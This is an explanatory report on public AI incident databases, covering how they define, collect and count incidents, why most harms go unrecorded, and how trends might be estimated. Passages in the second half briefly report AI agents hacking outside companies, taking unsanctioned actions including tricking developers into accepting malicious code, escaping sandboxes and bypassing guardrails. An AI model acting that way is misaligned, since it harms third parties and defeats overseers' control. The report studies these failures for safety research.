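# AI incident records as evidence for forecasting harm and for learning from failures

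## What is an AI incident, and who keeps the records?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system plays a part in harm to people, property or the environment. Some definitions also include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Since about 2018, volunteers, research centres and intergovernmental bodies have collected incidents in public databases, most of them built from news reports. Regulators and AI companies also keep their own records. The people who build these collections hope they will help prevent similar incidents.

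Incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the most prominent public collections, is an example of an AI incident record. At a first appointment with a urologist, an Australian patient agreed to the use of an AI "scribe", software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. The scribe reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to the patient's medical record. The database's front page shows a one-line title, a single source (a news story that Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, published on 14 August 2026) and the date the story was added, 18 September. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the manual for people who write the entries, lists the fields in each full entry: a date for the event, a neutral description of about 500 characters, the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use),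 the harmed party and the system itself.

None of those fields records how many consultations the same software wrote up correctly, so nobody can work out from the entry how often scribes invent things. The entry explains the cause of the error in a phrase at most. Atherton and McGregor describe the database's contents as "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm". The editors do not rule on every factual claim, so a story's inclusion does not mean that they have confirmed it.

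### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The AIID deliberately defines an incident broadly, as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, a claim in a lawsuit that no court has decided can qualify. An AI system can also be implicated without being to blame. Editors exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system's action, output or omission. Under this test, a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme is not an AI incident if the cause was ordinary weak access controls. A fraudster's use of a cloned voice to talk a parent out of money does count, even though the cloning tool worked exactly as its makers intended.

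Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm only when something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event is included. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the event is usually excluded because a built-in safeguard prevented the damage. A voice-cloning scam counts as near harm if a bank employee stops the customer from paying. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the older example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

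This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of a near miss. The AIID mostly leaves out cases in which only the last safeguard prevented harm, though an engineer would want to know how often those occur. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

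A hazard is a danger that could plausibly lead to harm, whether or not anything has happened yet. The AIID's closest term is "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the term and illustrated it with the finding that slight changes to a street sign can fool a machine-learning system. Nobody had yet exploited that weakness, so it was an issue and not an incident.

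The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs a large incident record of its own, draws the line in a different place. Under the definitions in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to one of these, but did not, is a hazard. The thwarted voice-cloning scam is therefore an incident in the AIID and a hazard at the OECD. (Laws that oblige companies to report, such as the EU's AI Act, set narrower thresholds again.)

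The OECD monitor uses a stricter definition of an incident than the AIID but has the larger record. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts the monitor's six-month average at 326 incidents a month at the start of 2026. The AIID's total for all of 2025 was 362. The size of a record evidently depends more on how it collects events than on how it defines them.

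Editors also have to decide where one event ends and the next begins. In the AIID, a "report" is a source document, and an "incident ID" is the numbered record that groups all the reports on one event. McGregor (2020) counted 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes under a single ID in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the paper that introduced the database. Editors add reports of a later lawsuit or recall to the existing ID instead of opening a new one. A "variant" is a separate event in which the same system does similar harm for similar reasons. McGregor, Paeth and Lam added that category in 2022 because they expected generative AI to produce failures faster than editors could write them up one by one.

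These rules leave much to editors' judgement. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a periodic list of new entries by one of the database's editors, lists one ID for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly, and separate IDs for two delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart. Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal has one ID, though an editor could defend treating the harm to each family as a separate incident, and nobody can say exactly when it began or ended. A count of recorded incidents is therefore a count of the IDs editors assigned, and one ID may cover a single minor crash or harm to thousands of people.

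### How the main collections are made

McGregor began work on the AIID in late 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies. It opened in 2020, and the Responsible AI Collaborative now maintains it. Anyone can submit a link to a published account, and editors also look for cases themselves. An editor checks each submission against the existing records, attaches it to an existing ID or opens a new one, and writes the title and description in cautious language. Editors prefer primary documents, such as court filings and recall notices, and avoid relying on paywalled articles. A public leaderboard credits the most active submitters. Stanford HAI judges the resulting records to be of higher quality than automated ones, but slower to be added and tilted towards English-language news.

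*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) draws on a download of the 874 incidents that the AI Incident Database (AIID) held on 13 January 2025. By 19 September 2026, the highest ID on the database's front page was 1697. The number of incidents is probably a little lower, since editors retire an ID when they find that it duplicates another.

Software, rather than an editor, picks the entries in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those on the same story into "events". The OECD's software takes in the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and these labels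 can override the event's first label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. Another model, o3-mini, uses three of the articles to write a title and summary and rate the severity. The software then checks for duplicates by finding the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and o3-mini determines whether the new one belongs with any of them.

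The software gathers articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. A crash that returns to the news when the case comes to trial could therefore be counted twice, whereas an AIID editor would file the second story under the first ID. The OECD used older machine-learning techniques until November 2024 and is still relabelling the earlier entries. It also gives inconsistent figures for the number of incidents or hazards recorded each day, about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

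At the start of December 2026, the OECD site listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. The newest was titled "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI". AIID editors would normally reject such an item because their rules exclude forecasts and speculative scenarios.

The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works more like the AIID. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes both as drawing mainly on news and trade media, along with public submissions that editors review. It puts the holdings of each in the hundreds. Sidhu and colleagues quote the AIAAIC's definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and that causes or could cause harm. This definition excludes private failures, which the other collections don't rule out but miss in practice.

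The fourth main collection, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, takes all its incidents from the AIID's reports, 1,600 of them at the latest count. A language-model pipeline from a company called Arcola AI labels each incident by type of risk, cause and severity. The severity scale, set out in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 categories of harm, from physical injury to damage to public knowledge, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". "Negligible" also covers cases with no reported harm of that type. One incident can score in several categories, so the category totals add up to more than the number of incidents. Because the scale rates single incidents, it cannot capture harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs.

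The MIT group reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the comparison, and it advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative. The tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation, and any failure missing from the AIID is also missing from the tracker.

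### Two dates for every entry

Anyone looking for trends in the AIID has to distinguish the date of an event from the date an editor entered it. Incident 1690 concerns a police lieutenant in Kansas who used a licence-plate reader system to monitor an estranged spouse. A local television station reported the arrest in October 2022, but an editor did not add the incident to the database until September 2026.

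Newspapers and reports usually quote yearly totals based on when the incidents happened. Stanford HAI counts fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Its chart starts in 2012, eight years before the database opened, so the cases from those first eight years were all added later. Editors keep adding old cases, so the totals for past years change and the 2025 figure is provisional.

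The roundups give counts by date of entry. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 101 IDs (1153 to 1253) for August to October 2025. Atherton's February 2026 roundup gave 108 for the next three months, the May roundup 109 and the August roundup 148. Editors added 336 IDs from the start of February to 19 September 2026, but not all of these incidents happened in 2026. Only about a third of the entries from Incident 1471 to Incident 1592, all added between May and July, carry an event date within those months. The oldest, a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of a British consumer journalist, is dated 1 January 2020. Several others are Kosovo election videos from 2025, which Atherton found by working backwards through the local press.

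The 148 entries in that batch also suggest what the database mostly covers. Atherton sorted 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence operations, 19 under errors in legal filings and other formal records, and 18 under robots, vehicles and other machines in the physical world. Each remaining group, including sexual deepfakes, chatbot harms and misbehaving AI agents, had 12 or fewer. Atherton warns against reading these groupings as a measure of how often each kind of harm occurs.

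### Classifying by cause or by harm

Groupings of this kind are informal. Formal schemes, or taxonomies, mostly classify incidents by cause or by harm. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy classifies them by cause. It records what a system was for, what technique it used and what technical fault probably led to the failure, and it marks each judgement as "known" or "potential". The harm framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. The MIT group has a scheme of each type. Its causal scheme records whether a human or an AI caused the incident, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Its other scheme sorts incidents into seven domains of risk.

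A scheme that classifies incidents by their technical causes fits many AIID incidents poorly. A deepfake scam, for example, involves no technical failure. Classifying incidents by hand is also slow. In 2024, when the database had more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with a classification under the Georgetown framework and 188 under Goals, Methods, and Failures. A reader who wants to know why systems fail therefore has much less evidence than the total number of incidents suggests.

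### Registers and company records

Two other kinds of record exist outside these public collections. One is the mandatory registers that regulators keep for particular sectors, which include AI when it is part of a regulated product. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives the American examples: the National Transportation Safety Board collects data on aviation incidents, the Food and Drug Administration on adverse drug events, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission on dangerous products. No government body yet collects data on AI failures across all sectors.

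AI companies see far more incidents than any newspaper does. Automated classifiers screen users' inputs and models' outputs, and other monitors check the logs later. Even so, Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Companies publish some of their findings in disclosures and technical post-mortems, which AIID editors use as sources. Much more stays in complaint files and bug trackers, where, McGregor observes, staff can record a problem without having to call it a "harm" in a document that a plaintiff's lawyer could use.

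### The argument from aviation

The case for a shared record comes from aviation. In the 2020 paper, McGregor noted that deaths per passenger mile in air travel had fallen 81-fold since 1970, and credited part of the fall to the industry's practice of investigating and archiving accidents and lesser incidents. McGregor argued that AI had no such archive, so companies kept making the same mistakes.

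McGregor argued that even well-meaning developers cannot foresee everything that may go wrong once a product is in use, but much of it has already gone wrong for somebody else. A manager planning a recommendation system for children could search the database, find Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content, and write requirements to prevent a repeat. A social network about to launch automatic translation could find the case of a user whom police arrested after "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them", and might decide to label machine translations clearly. Engineers working on a self-driving car's vision could learn from a system in China that publicly identified a woman as a jaywalker after detecting her picture on the side of a bus. McGregor also saw a use in office politics, because nobody can claim not to have known about a past failure once a colleague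 has sent round a link to it.

The comparison with aviation is weakest on data sources. American law requires the aviation industry to report, whereas the AI Incident Database (AIID) had to start from incidents that were already notorious, according to its *Initial Collection Methodology*. The AIID contains mostly press articles, while the aviation archive contains flight data and the findings of expert investigators. The 81-fold figure also reflects decades of better equipment and training, so it does not measure the archive's effect alone. Airliners are far more alike than AI systems such as medical scribes and robotaxis, as McGregor acknowledged from the start. In 2026, McGregor still held to the argument but conceded that the companies and governments meant to contribute their own records had not done so in the way the founders had hoped.

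According to Sidhu and colleagues, people now claim that public incident databases give forecasting and learning a firmer basis and hold companies to account through outside pressure. These uses require different data. A forecaster needs events counted the same way every year, and an engineer needs to know what broke. Holding a company to account requires its name, which forecasters and engineers have little need for.

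## Which failures reach the public record, and which do not?

Before an AI scribe's mistake becomes an entry like Incident 1695, someone has to notice a false statement in the medical record and work out that software, not the doctor, wrote it. A trace of the error has to survive, and someone has to tell a journalist or publish an account. An editor then has to find that account, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes this path as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. An incident that fails at any one of them does not reach the public record.

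### The six filters

Some failures go undetected even by people whose job is to look for them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that AI systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the intrusions had gone undetected. A job applicant whom a screening program rejects unfairly has much less information, usually only the rejection itself, which looks the same as a fair one.

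People who notice a harm may still attribute it to the wrong cause. A patient who finds a false statement in their medical notes could easily blame a tired doctor, and a customer denied a loan rarely learns whether a person or a model made the decision. Harm is harder to trace to AI that works in the background than to a chatbot, whose users know they are talking to an AI.

The harm also has to leave a lasting record. A clinic that corrects a wrong note immediately may keep no record of the mistake, and company staff who log a fault as a software bug may never connect it to an injury.

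Whoever holds the record must then disclose it, and companies have obvious reasons not to. New laws do not ensure that the public is told. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different authorities, none of which has a duty to combine or publish them. California's law on frontier AI, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and they don't require public disclosure either. The AIID has asked companies to contribute voluntarily. Its editors have tagged public responses from the companies involved since 2023, but *From Incidents to Insights* found none that a company appeared to have submitted itself.

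Once an account is public, the database still has to pick it up (capture). The OECD's software scans the news, while the AIID relies on people to submit incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors told the database's staff that they send in links to incidents they happen to read about. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press.

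The last filter is the database's rules on what counts as an incident. McGregor chose the word "incident" partly to broaden those rules. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, McGregor recalled rejecting "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" because they leave out intended harm. The AIID therefore includes deepfake scams.

### How the losses multiply

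The reporting rate is the share of incidents that end up in a given record. It is the product of the six pass rates, as long as each one is measured only among the incidents that got through the filters before it:

reporting rate = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5 × p6

The real pass rates are unknown, but hypothetical ones show how losses compound across six filters. If each filter passes 60% of the incidents that reach it, about 5% of all incidents end up in the record (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047), compared with about 53% if each filter passes 90%.

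Suppose a thousand dramatic incidents and a thousand quiet ones must each pass six filters to enter a database. If each filter passes 90% of the dramatic incidents and 60% of the quiet ones, the database will hold 531 dramatic incidents and 47 quiet ones. A reader would conclude that dramatic failures are eleven times as common, although the two kinds are equally common. Each filter favors dramatic incidents by a factor of only 1.5, but the bias compounds over six filters.

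The formula also shows that any single reform has a limited effect. If a strict disclosure law, for example, raised the share of harms that pass one filter from 60% to 90%, the reporting rate for the quiet harms would rise only from about 5% to 7%. And if people trace only one in twenty harms of some kind to AI, even perfect reporting from that point on could capture at most 5% of them.

### Harms that pass easily and harms that do not

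Mengesha and colleagues sort harms into three rough groups by how likely a public database is to include them. The most likely are sudden, novel, clearly caused by AI, and suffered by English speakers who are articulate and have some resources. For example, an American chatbot says something shocking, the exchange goes viral, and the company has to issue a statement. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is also likely to be included, because a regulator investigates it. Cases of algorithmic bias that become public through a lawsuit fall in the middle group, because someone has to be able to prove the bias and afford to sue.

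The example least likely to reach the public record is a credit-scoring model that marks down people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Every filter, from detection onwards, makes this harm less likely to be recorded. Each person affected loses a little, none can afford a court case, and no journalist takes an interest. Eventually the lender replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

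Language and fame matter even for harms that make the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to America's financial regulator, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. It links more incidents to OpenAI than to any company registered with that regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's products may cause more harm than most, more people may use them, or reporters may be more willing to write about ChatGPT than about a little-known product. It is impossible to distinguish between these explanations from the totals alone.

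Media attention can skew the record of a whole subject, such as harm to workers. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) examined 600 American entries in the OECD monitor that listed workers among those affected. The entries tended to concentrate in arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes over the use of performers' likenesses had drawn heavy coverage. Ledford warns that the number of news reports about an event may be unrelated to how exposed workers in that industry are. The monitor had also labelled 35% of the worker entries as future threats, meaning harm that had not happened yet, compared with 25% of entries overall.

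Incident databases tend to miss slow harms because they record events, each with a date and preferably a victim. When an employer gradually stops hiring junior staff, or a scheduling program makes a warehouse job a bit more exhausting each month, there may be no specific event to record. Very common harms also tend to be underreported. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of sexual deepfakes, which are so widespread that population surveys measure them better than incident reports do. A newspaper is unlikely to cover the five-hundredth case at a school, though it is no less harmful than the first.

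The AIID also depends on a few people. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, most submitters have sent in one report, while a few have sent in hundreds, and the most active are current or former editors of the database. Their interests and languages affect what it contains. The Kosovo election videos, for example, are there only because Atherton went looking for them. If nobody has done the same for, say, Paraguay, we can infer little about AI in Paraguay from the lack of Paraguayan entries.

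Even a recorded harm can be hard to find. The AIID had no label for harm to workers when Ledford downloaded its 721 incidents in August 2024, so Ledford searched the news reports for seven terms and read through the results. The searches returned about 126 incidents, of which 57 concerned labour. "Scheduling" returned six incidents, all relevant, but missed most of the 57. "Compensation" returned 33, of which only 11 were relevant.

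### Entries that should not count

Databases also contain entries that shouldn't be counted as separate incidents. The simplest are duplicates, which the OECD monitor's four-day window makes likely. Others are news articles about a general pattern that mention several cases or none in particular.

Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, three individual cases remained, with four people harmed. The eight entries for 2024 reduced to one case.

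The AIID had only 12 matches for 2025. Six were individual cases. Three were reports of safety tests, in which testers provoked a chatbot into a bad answer and no vulnerable user was involved. The other three were composite entries, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The researchers had a language model estimate the number of harmful conversations behind each entry. The estimated total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, with almost all of the 2025 total coming from two composite entries.

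A single entry can overcount harm while undercounting misbehaviour. Incident 1633 in the AI Incident Database concerns AI agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing in July 2026. The agents reportedly took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them attempts to trick real developers into accepting malicious code. Nobody identified any resulting harm. A yearly total includes the entry as one incident, although it should add 19 to a count of misbehaviour and nothing to a count of injuries.

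Some recorded incidents may not have involved AI at all. False legal citations are an example, because chatbots are known for inventing cases, but careless lawyers can also produce bad references on their own. Incident 1145 in the AI Incident Database concerns a brief with nearly 30 defective or fabricated citations, filed on behalf of Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow. The judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each and attributed the errors to either improper use of AI or gross carelessness. The title of [Incident 1447](#) refers to briefs "reportedly bearing hallmarks of hallucinations", which is an inference from what the citations looked like. Both entries are within the database's rules, but a count of entries leaves out the caution in their wording, and nobody knows how many of the database's false citations were written without AI.

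Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many AI harms go unreported that even a database with some overcounting gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is probably right for broad categories, but less reliable for rare, shocking events that the press covers thoroughly, because a few cases can generate dozens of entries. For example, the OECD monitor's 77 entries on chatbot-related tragedies in 2025 provided evidence for only three tragedies, so the entry count was not a sound lower bound.

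### How large is the gap?

Medical researchers have measured how much voluntary reporting can miss. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, applied three methods to the same 795 patient records from three American hospitals. In the most thorough method, trained reviewers searched each chart for "triggers", such as an order for a drug that reverses an overdose, and doctors then judged whether treatment had harmed the patient. This found 354 adverse events. An automated screen of the hospitals' administrative data found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four. The three methods together found 393 events, so voluntary reporting had caught about 1% of them.

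That 1% shouldn't be applied to AI. Hospital staff were reporting to their own employer, which is easier than getting a story into a newspaper, so the AIID may well capture a smaller share. But a death that makes headlines is much more likely to be recorded than a minor drug reaction on a ward. The reviewers' method does carry over, but outsiders lack the records it needs for AI systems. They could find the missing events only because hospitals keep a chart for every patient, including those who come to no harm.

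*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, gave some idea of what AI companies' logs contain. It cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done things an outside evaluator would consider problematic. These included escaping from sandboxes (sealed test environments), bypassing guardrails and hijacking websites. Many had not become public. By comparison, the highest ID in the AIID the month the report came out was 1697.

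The two numbers measure different things, though. The episodes took place both in internal testing and in the real world, and some of the tests resembled "red-teaming", in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The total also includes failed attempts, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused any real-world harm. Mills adds that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count. For instance, in one set of tests where the task was impossible without escaping the sandbox, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would yield 15,000 episodes. The Axios figure is good evidence that companies see a great many warning signs that outsiders do not, but much weaker evidence of how many people AI has hurt in incidents missing from the databases.

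Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimated that in 2025 American users had about 4 million conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, compared with the 12 entries in the AIID. They started from OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and assumed that other companies' chatbots have similar users and give similar answers. OpenAI measured its failure rate on especially challenging conversations, so the rate for ordinary ones may be lower. A poor answer is also much less serious than a death. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the database recorded almost none of these conversations.

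### Estimating what every list missed

Researchers can estimate the number of missing incidents without access to anyone's logs by comparing two separately compiled lists of the same kind of event. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 30 incidents are on both. The first list contains 30 of the second list's 150, or 20%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, then the first list probably contains about 20% of those as well. Its 200 incidents are then a fifth of the total, which must be about 1,000. In general:

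N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of incidents they share, and N is the estimated total. The two lists in the example together contain 320 different incidents, so the estimate implies that both missed another 680.

Corrections of this kind can change a comparison as well as a total. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) compared rates of the nerve disease ALS among American military personnel who were and were not sent to the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rates were 0.57 cases a year per 100,000 people for those sent and 0.38 for the others. After correction for missing cases, the rates were 0.76 and 0.44. The record had missed a larger share of cases among those sent, so it showed their rate as 1.5 times the others' instead of 1.7 times. Reporting rates very likely differ much more between types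 of AI harm than they did between these two groups.

The method's weak point is its assumption that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. AI incident databases violate this assumption because they draw on the same news coverage. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen and the press covers 250. One database includes 200 of those 250 and another includes 150. If the two selections are independent, they will share about 120 incidents, and the formula gives 200 × 150 / 120 = 250. That is the number of incidents in the news, and it leaves out the 750 that the press didn't cover. Dramatic incidents are likely to be on every list, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further.

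Poor matching, by contrast, inflates the estimate. If a researcher comparing the lists of 200 and 150 recognises only 15 of the 30 shared incidents, because the two databases gave the rest different titles and dates, the estimate doubles to 2,000. AI incidents would be hard to match because editors group them so differently.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this kind for AI incidents in general. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives the size of two collections on 5 May 2024, 905 entries in the AIAAIC repository and 657 in the AIID, but not how many incidents appear in both. If half of the AIID's incidents were also in the AIAAIC, the formula would give a total of about 1,800, and if four-fifths were, about 1,100. Either total would cover only incidents that had reached the press, and it would be rough because the two collections define an incident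 differently.

The closest attempt so far, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), examines when capture-recapture can estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from several incomplete logs. All of its data are synthetic, so it tests the method but gives no figure for real agents.

With three or more lists, statisticians can somewhat relax the assumption that the lists are independent. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) does this for deaths at sea. It records which reporting systems picked up each known incident, and uses those patterns to estimate how many incidents no system reported and how many people died in them. But extra lists are of limited use if they all come from the press. A similar estimate for AI incidents would need at least one list from another source, such as a regulator's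 crash filings, a hospital's complaints or a survey of people's own experiences. Even then the estimate would probably be too low, because a crash that a company must report to a regulator is often one that the press also covers.

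## Does a rising count mean that AI is doing more harm?

The AIID's yearly count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. A database that misses most incidents could still show whether harm is growing, as long as it missed the same share every year. But the count would also rise if people simply used AI more. Three factors multiply to produce it:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

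Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held, and the harm rate is the harm per unit of exposure. Suppose people hold a million conversations with a chatbot in one year, one in 10,000 does harm, and a database picks up a tenth of the harmful ones. The database then records 10 incidents. There are at least four ways it could record 30 the next year:

| What changed | Conversations | Harm rate | Reporting rate | Actual harms | Recorded count |
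|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (First year) | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| More use | 3 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 300 | 30 |
| A more dangerous chatbot | 1 million | 3 in 10,000 | 10% | 300 | 30 |
| More press interest | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| A safer chatbot, used far more | 6 million | 1 in 20,000 | 10% | 300 | 30 |

The count of incidents can rise just because press interest grew, without any extra harm. It can also rise while a product gets safer. If each conversation with a chatbot becomes half as risky but people have six times as many, the total harm triples. Harm per conversation shows whether the chatbot is getting safer, but a crisis line deciding how many staff to hire needs to know the total.

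The AIID's 55% rise is compatible with almost any of these explanations. If exposure tripled and the reporting rate stayed the same, the harm rate roughly halved. If exposure tripled but the reporting rate halved because journalists had tired of the subject, the harm rate hardly changed.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework to try to separate these factors using public data. It begins with a "monitoring question" in four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity that exposes the subject to harm, the risk event to be counted, and the timeframe. The template, called SORT, is "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" To write the question, an analyst must decide in advance what counts. For example, someone who asks about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help will find few full matches in a database and many partial ones,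 such as adults who died or teenagers who survived. A large surplus of partial matches suggests that the question is too narrow.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence for these estimates in four tiers. The best is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as a register of crashes. Next comes a figure pieced together from several partial sources, and then a plausible range from experts. The last tier is to abstain, which the analyst does if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. Incident databases supply only a minimum for the harm, so the estimate itself has to come from another source. The analyst gives the overall result the same confidence as the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure.

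The two trends together place the question in a category:

- **Escalating:** the harm rate is rising, and exposure is not falling.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising, but the harm rate is not.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling, but the harm rate is not, so fewer people face a risk that may be getting worse.
- **Receding:** the harm rate is falling, and exposure is not rising.
- **Unclassifiable:** the data cannot settle the direction of one or both trends.

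These labels don't describe the amount of harm. A problem labeled Mitigating can injure more people every year, and one labeled Receding can still be very large.

Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute figures because a stable bias cancels out. If a source records 5% of harms in each of two years, the ratio between its two counts equals the ratio between the true totals. The argument fails if the bias changes. If the source records 5% of harms one year and 10% the next, its count will double even if the number of harms stays the same. News coverage of AI is unlikely to have been stable since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

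### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example is the case behind the estimate of 4 million bad chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. The paper compares that year with 2024 and measures exposure as the number of conversations in which American users seek support over such thoughts.

No company publishes that number, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom roughly 18% were American. They used shares of web traffic to add users of other chatbots, and estimated about 34 million American weekly users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. They then applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% a week, which gave an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

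To estimate harm, the researchers multiplied the number of conversations each month by a failure rate. They derived the rates from results OpenAI published in October 2025 on how often successive models gave undesired answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The rates were about 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. The monthly figures add up to about 2.4 million conversations with undesired answers in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

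Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%. This puts the question in the Mitigating category.

The researchers also assigned probabilities to the categories. They judged, with 95% confidence, that their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. A program then repeatedly drew random values within those margins and classified each draw. The harm rate fell in about 82% of draws and rose in about 14%. The researchers counted only the difference between those two shares, about 68%, as evidence of a direction and assigned the rest to Unclassifiable. The final probabilities were 58.6% Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating.

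The harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by OpenAI's failure share, so dividing harm by exposure gives the failure share back. The rate for 2024 is the 60% that the researchers put in, and the rate for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each part of the year. The fall in the harm rate therefore comes from OpenAI's own finding that its newer models did better on its own tests. That finding may well be right, but the calculation adds no independent evidence for it.

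The probabilities have a related flaw. The program draws harm and exposure independently, although an overestimate of the number of users would inflate both and cancel out of the rate. It matters much more whether the failure shares hold for real conversations and for other companies' chatbots, and the simulation has no separate term for that. The 58.6% could therefore be too low or too high.

The assumption about other chatbots matters less than one might expect. If OpenAI had 60% of the use throughout 2025 and every other chatbot kept failing 60% of the time, the overall failure rate would still have fallen, to about 44%. A bigger worry is that the risk to particular groups, such as teenagers, could have risen while the average fell. Most of the well-known deaths involved teenagers, who are also drawn to companion apps designed to agree with their users.

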